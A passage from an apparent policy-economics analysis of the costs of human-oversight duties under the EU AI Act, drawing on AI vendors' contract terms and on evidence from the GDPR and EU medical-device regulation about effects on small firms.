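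The other labs are less specific. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment, credit and medicine, but OpenAI does not say who should do the review. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk fields "without human supervision", which could include monitoring the system without opening any individual file. A customer that wanted to review less could switch labs, but the Act would still apply.

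A customer might also describe its product differently, because Anthropic exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not themselves the final recommendation. A vendor could drop the ranking and sell one-paragraph summaries of each CV, with the weakest candidates' gaps in the first line. A hurried recruiter might then reject the same people as before, and the contract would not require anyone to review those decisions.

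The contracts also allocate the cost of mistakes. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for deciding where human review is appropriate. If a third party sues over a use that broke the usage policy, the customer must indemnify Anthropic, meaning that it pays for the legal defence and any damages. Anthropic indemnifies customers only against claims about intellectual property. Except for indemnities, each party's liability to the other is capped at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and neither can claim lost profits.

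Suppose a vendor pays Anthropic €20,000 a year for the model behind its CV tool. If a fault in the model drives away half the vendor's customers, the vendor can recover at most €20,000 in total and nothing for lost profits. If an agency using the tool skips the required review and a rejected applicant sues Anthropic, the vendor has to pay the whole judgment, because it is responsible for its users' breaches as well as its own. Anthropic would lose this protection to the extent that the claim arose from its own violation of the law. The vendor has good reason to demand that the agency cover the vendor's liability in the same way, though the agency may be the party least able to pay.

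OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 had a similar cap and a wider indemnity. The indemnity covered any third-party claim related to an application the customer had built, even if the customer had broken no rule. For AI agents, OpenAI's current terms make users responsible for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences".

Such terms are common in software generally. The website State of AI reports that TermScout, a contract analysis firm, found that 88% of AI vendors' contracts cap the vendor's liability, compared with 81% of contracts for ordinary online software. The customer's liability is capped in 38% of AI contracts and 44% of the others. AI contracts seem somewhat more one-sided than other software contracts, which already favour the vendor.

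None of these terms binds the rejected applicant, who never signed them, and none cancels a duty under the AI Act. Kretschmer and colleagues wanted the law to go further for systems that developers keep updating. They argued that the firm in contact with the public may have neither the knowledge nor the technical means to fix a model. They proposed a joint duty on developers and deployers to correct unlawful outputs quickly, with a ban on developers passing that duty on to deployers by contract. Article 25 contains no such ban. Kretschmer and colleagues also saw a risk in placing too much liability on developers, since large firms can carry legal risk more easily and developers might avoid any use for which they would be liable. A rule meant to protect the recruitment agency could therefore hurt the small vendor that supplies it.

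### Building a safeguard or writing an instruction

Article 14(3) leaves the vendor of the CV tool some choice about how much of the work to pass to the agency. The vendor could build a screen that shows the reason for each low score and the passage in the CV behind it, or it could write in the manual that a competent person must check every ranking before use.

Suppose the screen costs €60,000 to develop and cuts a review from six minutes to four. At €32 an hour, an agency that reviews 2,000 applicants a year saves €2,133. If the vendor has 200 such customers, together they save about €427,000 a year. The vendor could recover its costs with a one-off charge of €300 per agency, and each agency would still save money in the first year.

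The vendor may still choose the manual, because it pays for the screen while its customers pay for the extra review time. It will build the screen only if buyers compare products by review time as well as by licence fee. Many small deployers probably won't make that comparison, since they have not yet budgeted for oversight. A vendor that spent the €60,000 and raised its price could lose sales to a cheaper product that takes longer to oversee.

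A hospital group that buys for 30 hospitals can require the screen in its tender and insist that the vendor pay for errors the screen should have revealed. That liability gives the vendor its own reason to build the safeguard. A twelve-person agency has to accept the standard contract. If that contract makes the agency liable for any use that departs from the manual, a long and demanding manual protects the vendor even when nobody could follow it. Article 26 reinforces this by requiring deployers to use the system according to the provider's instructions.

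Large deployers do not always get what they want either. Schnurr describes a hospital that links AI systems from four vendors. One system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but changes the spread of its scores, and the alarms become less reliable although nobody has changed the alarm system. Perhaps neither vendor has made a substantial modification. Until somebody finds the cause, the ward's nurses have to deal with false alarms and watch for missed ones.

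When its model controls equipment that could injure someone, Anthropic requires that a qualified person be able to stop the equipment at any time. The equipment or a separate controller must also enforce limits on speed, force or temperature, regardless of what the model does. The customer pays for these limits only once per design, and they keep working even when the operator is tired.

### The cost to reviewers

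Part of the deployer's cost becomes income for people employed to check rankings because the law or a contract requires it. Staff are worse off when their employer adds this duty without adding time. For a vacancy with 200 applicants, six-minute reviews would take 20 hours. If a manager allows only four hours, each review is cut to 72 seconds. The agency saves €512, and the consultant either works late or approves rankings she has barely looked at.

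If one of those rankings later turns out to be discriminatory, the records will contain the approval of a competent person who had the authority to change it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation that runs it.

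Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a control room light suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. On the Air France flight, the autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. The operators made serious mistakes in both accidents, but designers and managers had shaped the situations they faced. Because these are studies of famous accidents, they show how blame can fall on an operator but not how often it does.

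Human oversight rules can narrow or widen the gap between responsibility and control. The AI Act and Anthropic both insist that the reviewer have real authority, which helps narrow it. But a consultant with 72 seconds per CV can make little use of that authority, and Anthropic's clause makes the reviewer responsible for accuracy without mentioning time. The contract binds the customer, not its employees, and employers usually have to pay damages for mistakes their staff make at work. The consultant is more likely to face a warning, dismissal or a damaged reputation. The trade unions are responding to the same problem when they demand that accountability stay with those who design and deploy the technology.

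Some reviewers also suffer from the material they review. Kretschmer and colleagues warn that human oversight can cause lasting psychological and emotional distress, especially in content moderation, where people check posts that software has flagged as violent or abusive. They cite a 2021 review of research on moderators' well-being. Reading CVs is not comparable, and content moderation lies largely outside the Act's high-risk uses. But the same review rate can harm reviewers more or less depending on what they have to look at. An employer's accounts include any sick leave and counselling it provides, but not distress that continues after a moderator has left. Evidence is lacking on how oversight affects the health of people who review loan or hiring decisions.

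### The cost to the public

Employers who pay the agency €2.40 more per applicant will try to recover it from their customers or by offering new staff less. By then the sum is too small to trace, and most people are more likely to notice delay. If a bank's software rejects a loan application within a second but the bank's reviewer checks rejections only on Fridays, the applicant may wait a week for an answer. Reviewing only rejections would spare successful applicants the wait, though Anthropic's contract does not allow this for loans.

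A public body usually cannot raise its prices. Reviewing all 100,000 claims at the benefits office would take 10,000 hours a year, or roughly six full-time posts. If the government pays for new staff, taxpayers bear the €320,000. If the budget stays the same, staff must take those hours from other work, and people who need the office for something else wait longer. The Commission's estimates do not include these delays, although a delay in benefits may matter more to someone without income than any item in the compliance budget.

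Without review, people who receive wrong decisions bear the cost instead. A simple comparison shows when review is worth its price:

benefit per review = error rate × share of errors the reviewer corrects × harm per error

If the software makes one serious error in 1,000 decisions and the reviewer corrects half of these errors, a review that costs €3.20 pays for itself when the average error does more than €6,400 of harm. At one error in 100, the threshold falls to €640. The harm from wrongly refusing someone several months of benefits could easily exceed either figure, while the harm from wrongly refusing a €200 loan probably would not.

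A firm that considers only its own finances will review too little, because most of the harm from mistakes falls on others. This is less true of mistakes in the applicant's favour. An insurer that pays an invalid claim loses its own money and has good reason to look for such errors, so Anthropic's waiver for favourable decisions removes little protection there. But when a public office grants a benefit by mistake, taxpayers bear the loss.

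Hiring errors are harder to value. When the CV tool wrongly ranks a good candidate 150th, that person may lose a year's salary, but someone else gets the job. The loss to society is the difference between the two candidates' work plus any unfairness in how the tool treats people, and it may be much smaller than the rejected candidate's loss. An economist who counts only the total loss would therefore call for fewer CV reviews than a lawyer who asks whether each applicant was treated fairly.

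## What data protection law did to small firms

In theory, a fixed compliance cost can drive a small vendor out of business and leave its customers with fewer suppliers. People debating the AI Act usually look to the GDPR for evidence of whether this happens. The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018 to almost any organisation that handles personal data about people in the EU. Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, estimates that it affects more than 20 million firms and notes that it sets no minimum firm size. Small firms get some relief on record-keeping but otherwise follow the same rules as large ones.

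Because the law took effect on a single date, researchers can compare firms shortly before and after it. Finding unaffected firms for comparison is harder, because the law also covers foreign companies that sell to people in the EU. The weight a study deserves depends largely on how it deals with this problem.

Small firms had reason to take the law seriously. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger, but regulators also impose much smaller ones. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compiles 1,730 published fines, a quarter of which were under €2,000 and imposed on small businesses.

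### Consent and the choice of vendors

Years before the GDPR applied, some economists expected privacy rules to favour large firms. *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2015) modelled a market in which firms need consumers' consent to use their data. It concluded that consent rules impose costs on every firm, but firms with a wide range of services may gain an advantage, while small and new firms suffer most.

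Campbell and his co-authors reasoned that giving consent takes a consumer some effort, which a firm with many services can spread over all of them. Suppose reading and accepting a consent notice takes 20 cents' worth of a user's time. A platform with ten services asks once, or 2 cents per service. A small company also has to ask once, but for a single service that is slightly better, worth 10 cents more to the user. The user would have chosen the small company, but the notices put the platform ahead by 8 cents. A paid service could cut its price in response, but a free service funded by advertising can't, and they expected the harm to be worst there.

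Websites offer a partial test, because anyone can see which outside companies they work with. When a browser opens a page, it also contacts the vendors that supply the site's adverts, visitor statistics or videos. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded these contacts for more than 27,000 popular sites, using software that made the visitor appear to be in France. They scanned the sites just before the GDPR took effect and 13 more times by early December 2018.

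Within a week, the average number of vendors per site fell from 14.5 to 12.4, mostly within days of the deadline. Sites disproportionately kept the big vendors. Johnson and his co-authors measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares. Ten firms with 10% each score 10 × 10², or 1,000, and a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. A vendor's share here is its share of all links between sites and vendors, so the index does not measure sales or prices. The index for all vendors together rose from 146 to 171.

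| Type of vendor | Vendors per site after 1 week | Concentration after 1 week | Vendors per site after 27 weeks | Concentration after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | −14.4% | +17.3% | +0.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | +25.3% | −6.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +2.3% | +5.0% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | +5.8% | −1.6% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | +3.8% | −3.2% | −3.6% |

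The rise in concentration came from Google and Facebook. Among all the other vendors, concentration fell by 6.2%. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook also lost customers, but their rivals lost more. Facebook's reach fell from 49.8% of sites to 45.0%.

Consent seems to have had little to do with the rise. The index went up by 25 points both among sites that used a privacy tool, such as a consent pop-up, and among sites that did not. Johnson and colleagues also cite an August 2018 survey of 1,000 popular European sites, none of which listed its vendors on the first consent screen. Visitors had little chance to reject an unfamiliar vendor, so the websites themselves must have chosen which vendors to use.

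Sites may have kept the large vendors because those vendors had better products or because they seemed legally safer. The scans cannot separate these motives, but one result suggests that legal risk mattered. Concentration rose by 19.3% among vendors that probably handled personal data and by only 5.6% among those that probably did not. If sites had only been dropping weak products, the two figures should have been closer.

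Johnson and his co-authors had no control group, since even American sites may treat European visitors with care. Still, the drop was so sudden that it is hard to attribute to anything but the GDPR. The recovery is harder to interpret. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the deadline, and if that growth had continued, the average site would have had about 15 vendors by December instead of 14.6. Regulators also issued no fines over these practices until the end of 2020, so sites may have concluded that it was safe to return to their old vendors.

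Peukert and colleagues, whose work Johnson and his co-authors discuss, studied how websites treated American visitors and also found higher concentration, led by Google. Zhuo and colleagues found no short-run effect on the links between the networks that carry internet traffic. The two results are compatible because website vendors account for only a small part of that traffic.

### Apps and start-ups

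The most dramatic figures come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the law took effect, and 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when it did. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later. Entry of new apps fell by 47.2%.

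Many of the missing apps would have found users. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell by more than 40%, nearly as much as entry overall. Using a model of the app market, it estimates that lower entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, before counting any gain in privacy.

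In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store, compared with 37.7% to 50% for six other countries, including India, Japan and Russia. If the GDPR caused the exits, one might expect the EU rate to be higher than the others. Janßen and colleagues interpret the similar rates as a sign that the law affected developers everywhere. The similar rates could also have a cause unrelated to the EU, such as a clean-up by Google, which removed more than 700,000 apps in 2017 for breaking its policies.

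Some good evidence suggests that the GDPR, rather than Google's own rules, caused these changes. Google's main privacy deadline for developers was in March 2017, too early to explain the jump in exits. Among apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or messages, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of apps that asked for none. Entry also fell by half in Apple's store, where Google sets no rules. The Apple comparison covers only entry, so the evidence that the GDPR reduced new apps is stronger than the evidence that it removed a third of existing ones.

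The store data count apps and do not compare small developers with large ones. In October 2019 the team surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers who had gone out of business could not answer, so the survey probably understates the losses.

After the General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in May 2018, young European technology companies also closed fewer investment deals and raised less money relative to those in the United States and the rest of the world. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) report this in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*. As they explain in an article for Competition Policy International, the data ran from 2014 to 2019, and the other countries included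 Canada, China, Israel and India. The effect was strongest for newer companies, those that worked with data and those that sold to consumers. It was much weaker between 2016 and 2018, when the law existed but did not yet apply.

The size of the effect is less certain. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports, from an early version of the study, that the number of deals fell by 17.6% and the amount per deal by 39.6%. The same article also reports a drop of about 15% in weekly investment for each combination of state and type of technology, or $3.38 million from an average of $23.18 million. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* puts the drop in investment at 36%, based on the published version. All of these figures are relative to other countries, so an investment boom in America would produce part of the gap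 even if European founders raised as much as before.

Newer work suggests that the law may have put investors off by making European companies harder to assess from abroad. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors became less likely to lead a funding round for a European company or to fund one alone. The lead investor normally does most of the assessment, which presumably became harder once it had to cover compliance with European privacy law.

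### Costs and profits by size of firm

Demirer and his co-authors made the cleanest comparison, using a large cloud computing provider's monthly records of how much data firms stored and how much computing they bought. They compared about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,000 that used only American ones, matching them by industry and earlier usage. The European firms stored 12.9% less data in the first year of the GDPR than if they had followed the American trend, and 25.7% less in the second. Their computing was 7.8% lower than that trend in the first year and 15.4% lower in the second.

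Storing less data is not a cost in itself, so the team calculated what rise in the price of data would have led firms to cut back as much. They first estimated how firms adjust their mix of data and computing when cloud prices change. After May 2018, European firms moved away from data by more than prices or the American trend could explain. A 22.4% increase in the cost of data would have produced the same shift. The equivalent increase was 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth.

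Demirer and colleagues measured only costs that grow with the amount of data, such as security, customers' requests to see or delete their records, and the risk of a breach. Even on these costs, the smallest firms seem to have paid about twice as much per unit as the largest. The team suggests that larger firms have better resources for compliance. The estimates for individual firms are noisy, and about 15% are negative, but the average falls steadily as firm size increases. This result complicates the simple split between fixed and per-decision costs, in which small and large firms pay the same for each review.

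The effect on total costs was small because data is a small part of what most firms spend. Variable production costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing, a total of €18.1 billion a year for all EU firms in these industries. These figures exclude fixed costs, such as appointing a data protection officer, where small firms should be at the greatest disadvantage. Surveys that try to cover all costs give far higher figures, and Demirer and his co-authors cite averages from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest companies. The recruitment agency, with sales of €1 million, plainly did not spend $1.7 million, and most small businesses in the survey cited by Renda and colleagues reported far less.

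Evidence on profits is weaker. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) compared about 277,000 patent-holding firms outside the EU by how much their industries sell to European consumers. Profits fell by 2.1% among the more exposed technology firms, while their sales did not change. Across all industries studied, they found no significant effect on profits or sales.

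Frey and Presidente conclude from the accounts that most of the cost was a one-off, for example new computer systems. The exposed technology firms' ordinary operating expenses did not rise, but their non-recurring expenses rose by about a fifth and their wage bill by about a tenth. From 2019 the effect on profits was no longer significant. However, the 2019 data cover only about half as many firms as earlier years, which makes any lasting effect harder to detect.

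Frey and Presidente's results on firm size depend on how they measure it. When they sorted firms by sales, small and large ones fared alike. By number of employees, the loss was about two percentage points greater for small firms, and by total assets, only small firms had a significant loss. They still conclude that smaller companies bore the main burden, but urge caution because large, productive firms are over-represented in their database. An earlier version, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), made a stronger claim, that the GDPR had significantly harmed firms in general and that the fall in profits at small technology companies was almost double the average. It therefore matters which version a quoted figure comes from.

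*Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, by Koski and Valmari, compares European firms with American ones. In the GDPR's first year, profit margins at data-intensive European firms grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at their American counterparts, and SMEs did worst. The data end in 2018, so they cannot show whether the smaller firms caught up.

Few of these results extend beyond 2020. Demirer and his co-authors ended their main comparison in March of that year because the pandemic and a new Californian privacy law would have confounded it. When they added three more quarters, the effects seemed to level off but did not disappear. Profits may therefore have recovered from the one-off expense while the running cost of holding data stayed higher, which would reconcile the two studies.

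### Which effects an oversight duty would share

An oversight duty most resembles the GDPR's paperwork requirements. Janßen and her co-authors surveyed German developers, and 85% named administrative burdens as a challenge, 48% additional costs and 36% a lack of knowledge about the details. Small companies that have to write an oversight procedure would probably give similar answers, so an oversight duty should put them at a similar disadvantage.

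Much of the expense of data protection ends once a firm has rewritten its privacy policy and updated its systems. The cost of oversight is less likely to fade, because someone has to oversee a high-risk system for as long as the firm uses it, and most of the official cost estimate is that person's salary. The lasting increase in the cost of data is therefore a better guide to the cost of oversight than the short dip in profits. Oversight may also cost more. For the recruitment agency, a service firm, the GDPR figure of 0.16% of production costs would be at most €1,600 a year. The Commission's estimate for overseeing one system is €5,000 to €8,000, three to five times as much, although the GDPR figure leaves out fixed costs.

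The GDPR also restricted a source of revenue for many companies. An app funded by targeted advertising lost part of its income if users refused to share their data, and 38% of the ad-funded developers in the German survey reported lower revenue. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, by contrast, do not reduce the data available to a CV tool. The falls in app entry and data storage after the GDPR are therefore a poor guide to how oversight will affect most firms. The closest parallel to the ad-funded apps is a business that depends on making instant decisions without staff, such as the lender of €200 loans.

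Customers might drop small vendors under either law. A website that kept Google and dropped a lesser-known rival may have reasoned much as the forklift maker Jungheinrich does about its smaller AI suppliers. But a website can remove an advertising vendor by deleting a few lines of code, and it often has several others. A hospital that replaces its triage software has to retrain staff and move records, so it will probably stay with its supplier until the contract ends. Small vendors would then lose new sales over years instead of existing customers within days. The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare in writing that the system complies, which gives a cautious buyer something to rely on besides the vendor's size. How far buyers can rely on that declaration will depend on whether authorities check it.

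Large platforms' advantage in obtaining consent hardly applies to human oversight, because no applicant has to agree before a consultant checks a ranking. The model by Campbell et al. is therefore of little use here. The websites' behaviour suggests that consent was not the main cause of concentration under the GDPR either.

Foreign vendors may react more strongly than European ones. Johnson and his co-authors found that sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly European visitors. They suspect the fines were the reason, because a company with few European customers risked a share of its worldwide revenue for a small part of its business. The AI Act also ties its maximum fines to worldwide revenue. An American company with three European customers for its hiring software might drop them, and those customers would have fewer vendors to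 choose from.

Several kinds of data in the GDPR studies support the claim that small firms pay relatively more for the same procedures. The studies give much less reason to expect oversight duties to concentrate a market. The clearest increase in concentration occurred in online advertising, where two companies already dominated and switching is almost free. Outside advertising, most of the increase in concentration disappeared within seven months.

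### The right to human intervention

Article 22, the rule on fully automated decisions, is the part of the GDPR most like an oversight duty. None of these studies isolates its cost. They estimate the effect of the whole law from the date it took effect, and all its duties began that day. Demirer and his co-authors' list of the articles that made data more expensive includes those on security, record-keeping and customers' requests, but not Article 22. The effects of Article 22 should be greatest at banks, insurers and employers, and are unlikely to show up among website vendors and phone apps.

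A study of banks before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018 would miss much of the cost of its right to human review. EU law had included a similar right since the Data Protection Directive of 1995, so some lenders already had staff to review automated refusals. A comparison of 2017 with 2019 would show only the effect of what changed, such as the higher fines.

In the existing research, the cost most similar to that of human review on demand is the cost of answering customers' requests to see, correct or delete their data. Both require a staff member to open a file and handle one person's case, and the work grows with the number of people who ask. Demirer and his co-authors count these requests among the variable costs, but their estimate combines them with the costs of security and the risk of a breach.

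The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 allows a better test, because it widened Article 22 without changing the other duties in the GDPR. Researchers could compare lenders that relied heavily on outside scores with lenders whose staff already assessed each application. British lenders could be a second comparison group for the first year or two, because they work under a nearly identical law but the ruling does not bind them. If the ruling led EU lenders to hire reviewers, take longer over applications or charge more for small loans, these comparisons would give a direct estimate of what a right to human review costs and how much of that cost borrowers pay.

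## What medical-device rules did to small manufacturers

Medical-device rules are a closer precedent for the AI Act than data-protection rules. EU device law sorts products by risk, and a manufacturer's duties grow with the risk class. Independent notified bodies examine devices above the lowest class before sale. Much medical AI already has to meet these rules, and AI software that needs a notified body's review under device law is also a high-risk system under the AI Act.

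The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 replaced directives from the 1990s and has applied since May 2021. Lawmakers wanted stricter checks after the French company Poly Implant Prothèse spent years filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material its notified body had approved. A related regulation covers diagnostic tests on blood and other samples.

### From risk class to certificate

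A manufacturer first classifies its product by intended purpose. Sticking plasters are in Class I and pacemakers in Class III, with Classes IIa and IIb between them. Makers of most Class I products can declare compliance themselves.

The manufacturer then gathers clinical evidence that the device is safe and works as intended. Published studies of similar devices may be enough for a simple product, but an implant usually needs a study on patients. For devices above Class I, a notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. If it issues a certificate, the manufacturer can sell the device throughout the EU. The manufacturer must then monitor the device, report serious incidents and update its safety reports. The notified body also returns for regular audits.

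The regulation also moved many programs into higher classes. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Under the old directives, developers could put many such programs in Class I and assess their own compliance. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, place most diagnostic and therapeutic software in Classes IIa and IIb. Developers of older Class I programs that moved up have until the end of 2028 to obtain a certificate if they applied by May 2024 and signed a contract with a notified body by September 2024.

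Some developers avoid the higher device classes by making a less capable product. One innovator interviewed for *Navigating Medical Device Certification* was "keeping it on purpose to a medical device class I". A consultant described companies that removed features because they feared the cost and the wait. Doctors and patients lose those features, but compliance budgets don't include that loss. A vendor would be doing much the same if it replaced a ranking of applicants with CV summaries to escape Anthropic's review clause.

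### What certification costs

The most detailed figures come from the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the two device regulations. Commission staff interpreted manufacturers' answers as covering everything they had spent on a certificate, including documents, clinical data and staff. A separate survey of notified bodies covered only the fees those bodies charged. The table gives averages, with the number of manufacturers that answered in brackets.

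| Item | Quality management system | Product documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, first certificate | €641,878 (25) | €616,981 (14) |
| Total cost, latest certificate | €882,988 (56) | €385,617 (33) |
| Notified body's fee, latest certificate | €48,968 | €68,309 |
| Total yearly upkeep | €73,244 (51) | €48,503 (31) |
| Notified body's fee for yearly upkeep | €23,469 | €16,571 |

The fee is about 6% of the cost of the latest quality-system certificate and 18% of the cost of the latest product certificate. These shares are rough because they combine two surveys, but most of the cost seems to be the manufacturer's own work. A discount on fees, such as the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives small companies, would therefore reduce only a small part of the total cost.

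One large company can distort averages from so few answers. For diagnostic tests, five manufacturers reported an average of €1.2 million for a first quality-system certificate. One of them had paid €5.5 million for a certificate covering many devices, and without that company the average falls to €131,823. The averages for device certificates may have a similar problem. Three of the four are well above the €264,400 to €401,450 that the 2021 AI cost study projected for a 100-person device maker's whole first year, but the firms that answered may be much larger.

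Large manufacturers paid 165% more than SMEs for their latest quality-system certificate. The European Commission could not tell whether this reflected riskier devices or company size, and it had no data on the cost relative to sales. If an SME had sales of €10 million and a large company had sales of €500 million, the large company would pay 2.65 times as much for a certificate but have 50 times the sales, so a certificate would cost the SME about 19 times as much relative to sales. The SME's disadvantage would also depend on how many certificates each company needed, and it would disappear if the large company needed 19 for every one the SME needed.

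It is less clear how much the 2017 regulation raised these costs. MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' association, estimates that device makers will spend 50% more on maintenance and recertification over five years than under the old directives. The association campaigns for lighter rules and gives no response rate with the figure. The European Commission reports that notified bodies' fees rose significantly, so part of the manufacturers' cost is extra income for those bodies. Health professionals at one Commission workshop also reported higher prices for some devices. This suggests that manufacturers pass on some of the cost, but one workshop cannot show how much.

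### The cost of waiting

According to the European Commission, a quality-system certificate usually takes 6 to 18 months to obtain, or 13 to 24 months together with a product certificate. The manufacturer and the notified body each account for about half of that time. Azamatov and colleagues cite reported medians of 19 to 22 months from application to certificate.

Certification delays are most expensive for a firm with nothing else to sell. A ten-person start-up might spend €60,000 a month on wages. If certification takes 24 months instead of 13, the extra 11 months cost €660,000, slightly more than the average cost of a first certificate. Some of those wages may pay for useful work on the next product, but the start-up still has to raise the money. A large manufacturer can pay its staff from sales of older devices.

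In the first years there were too few notified bodies, partly because approving one took 1,041 days on average. By October 2025 there were 51 for medical devices, and the European Commission found that people in the sector no longer saw capacity as the main problem. Poor applications also cause delay. In the Commission's survey, 71% of notified bodies considered more than half of the clinical evaluation reports they received incomplete or inaccurate. Notified bodies have an interest in blaming applicants, but *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a review, also identifies lack of knowledge as an obstacle, especially for start-ups. A small company may have to hire a specialist before it can submit a complete file.

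### Which products disappear

Evidence on withdrawals is much weaker, and the European Commission gives no count of withdrawn products by firm size. It concludes that nobody can yet credibly estimate how much the regulations alone have reduced the supply of devices. Its call for evidence drew 393 responses that mentioned reduced availability, and 132 of those reported disproportionate effects on SMEs and niche products. People with complaints are more likely to answer such a call, so that share may overstate how common the problem is.

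The evaluation also quotes two surveys by the manufacturers' association without giving their response rates. In the 2022 survey, over half of manufacturers planned to reduce their product range. In the 2024 survey, 52% intended to move their orphan devices, which treat rare conditions, to the new rules, and 29% planned to move none. The association has an interest in showing that the rules do damage, and manufacturers may not carry out their plans to withdraw products.

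Manufacturers told the Commission that they discontinued devices because of low sales, low profits or revenue that did not justify a new approval. The cost figures make this plausible. A product that earns €40,000 a year before compliance costs would not cover the average €48,503 cost of maintaining its certificate. A large company would drop that product as readily as a small one would, but for a small manufacturer this may mean losing the whole business rather than one line in a catalogue.

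Administrative records do not show a mass withdrawal of devices so far. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn authorities before a supply interruption that could harm patients. The European Commission counted 40 warnings, about a third of them for devices without an alternative. By October 2024, manufacturers had filed 28,069 applications and notified bodies had issued 10,554 certificates, compared with 25,034 under the earlier directives. Commission staff describe the two certificate totals as comparable, though the newer one is 42% of the older. One certificate can cover many devices, so neither total measures how many products hospitals can buy. Any mass withdrawal may come only when the transition periods end in 2027 and 2028.

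Hospitals that make their own diagnostic tests may also give up some of them. One source in the evaluation estimated that the regulatory burden would end 75% of such tests. A hospital that builds its own AI system could face a similar choice, because it would be both the provider and the deployer.

Team-NB (2026), the association of notified bodies, reports that more than half of the micro and small manufacturers selling devices in the EU are based outside it. When one of these manufacturers leaves the EU market, Europe is harmed mainly because its patients can no longer get the product. Team-NB's members earn fees from certification, but this figure comes from their client records and does not obviously favour them.

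### The proposed revision and medical AI

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of both regulations. It would set statutory time limits for assessments, create faster routes for breakthrough and orphan devices, and let firms do more paperwork digitally. According to a European Parliament summary, the Commission could also charge fees for services such as regulatory advice, with possible reductions for SMEs. Azamatov and colleagues, who updated their legal sources to October 2026, report that the proposal still needed approval from Parliament and the member states.

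A separate regulation, already adopted, sets time limits for notified bodies from 25 February 2027. They will have 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 days for the quality-system audit, 90 days for the technical documentation and 20 days for the decision. The total is 260 days, or about eight and a half months. If notified bodies account for half of the current 13 to 24 months, their share is six and a half to twelve months, so the limits would shorten the slowest cases and hardly affect the fastest. The limits do not add staff, and the regulation still allows a limited number of interruptions.

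From 2028, each notified body must also publish its median assessment time and median total cost. These figures will reduce the dependence on manufacturers' own accounts, but they will not include the work manufacturers do themselves.

The December proposal would also have freed medical devices from most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements by moving device law from Section A of the Act's Annex I, where those requirements apply directly, to Section B, where most do not. The Digital Omnibus instead left devices in Section A, so makers of medical AI will have to satisfy both laws from 2 August 2028, except where the European Commission uses its new power to limit overlapping requirements. The Commission had already found that these manufacturers were unsure about assessments and timing because it was difficult to authorise notified bodies to check a device under both laws at once.

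A small software company that substantially redesigns an older diagnostic program in late 2028 could need both a new device certificate and full AI Act compliance within a few months.

### What happened when American rules eased

OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015) describes a working paper by the economist Ariel Dora Stern that covered 847 approvals under the FDA's strictest procedure, in 249 product categories, between 1977 and 2007. The first device of each kind waited an average of 7.2 months longer for approval than those that followed it. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* notes that in drug regulation, by contrast, early entrants have an advantage.

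According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, first devices spent about 34% longer in approval than the first follow-on product, and smaller developers were less likely to be first. Summaries from OrthoStreams and Smith School of Business both put the cost of the delay at about 7%, but OrthoStreams gives it as a share of research and development spending, and Smith School of Business as a share of the product's expected lifetime revenue, normally a larger sum.

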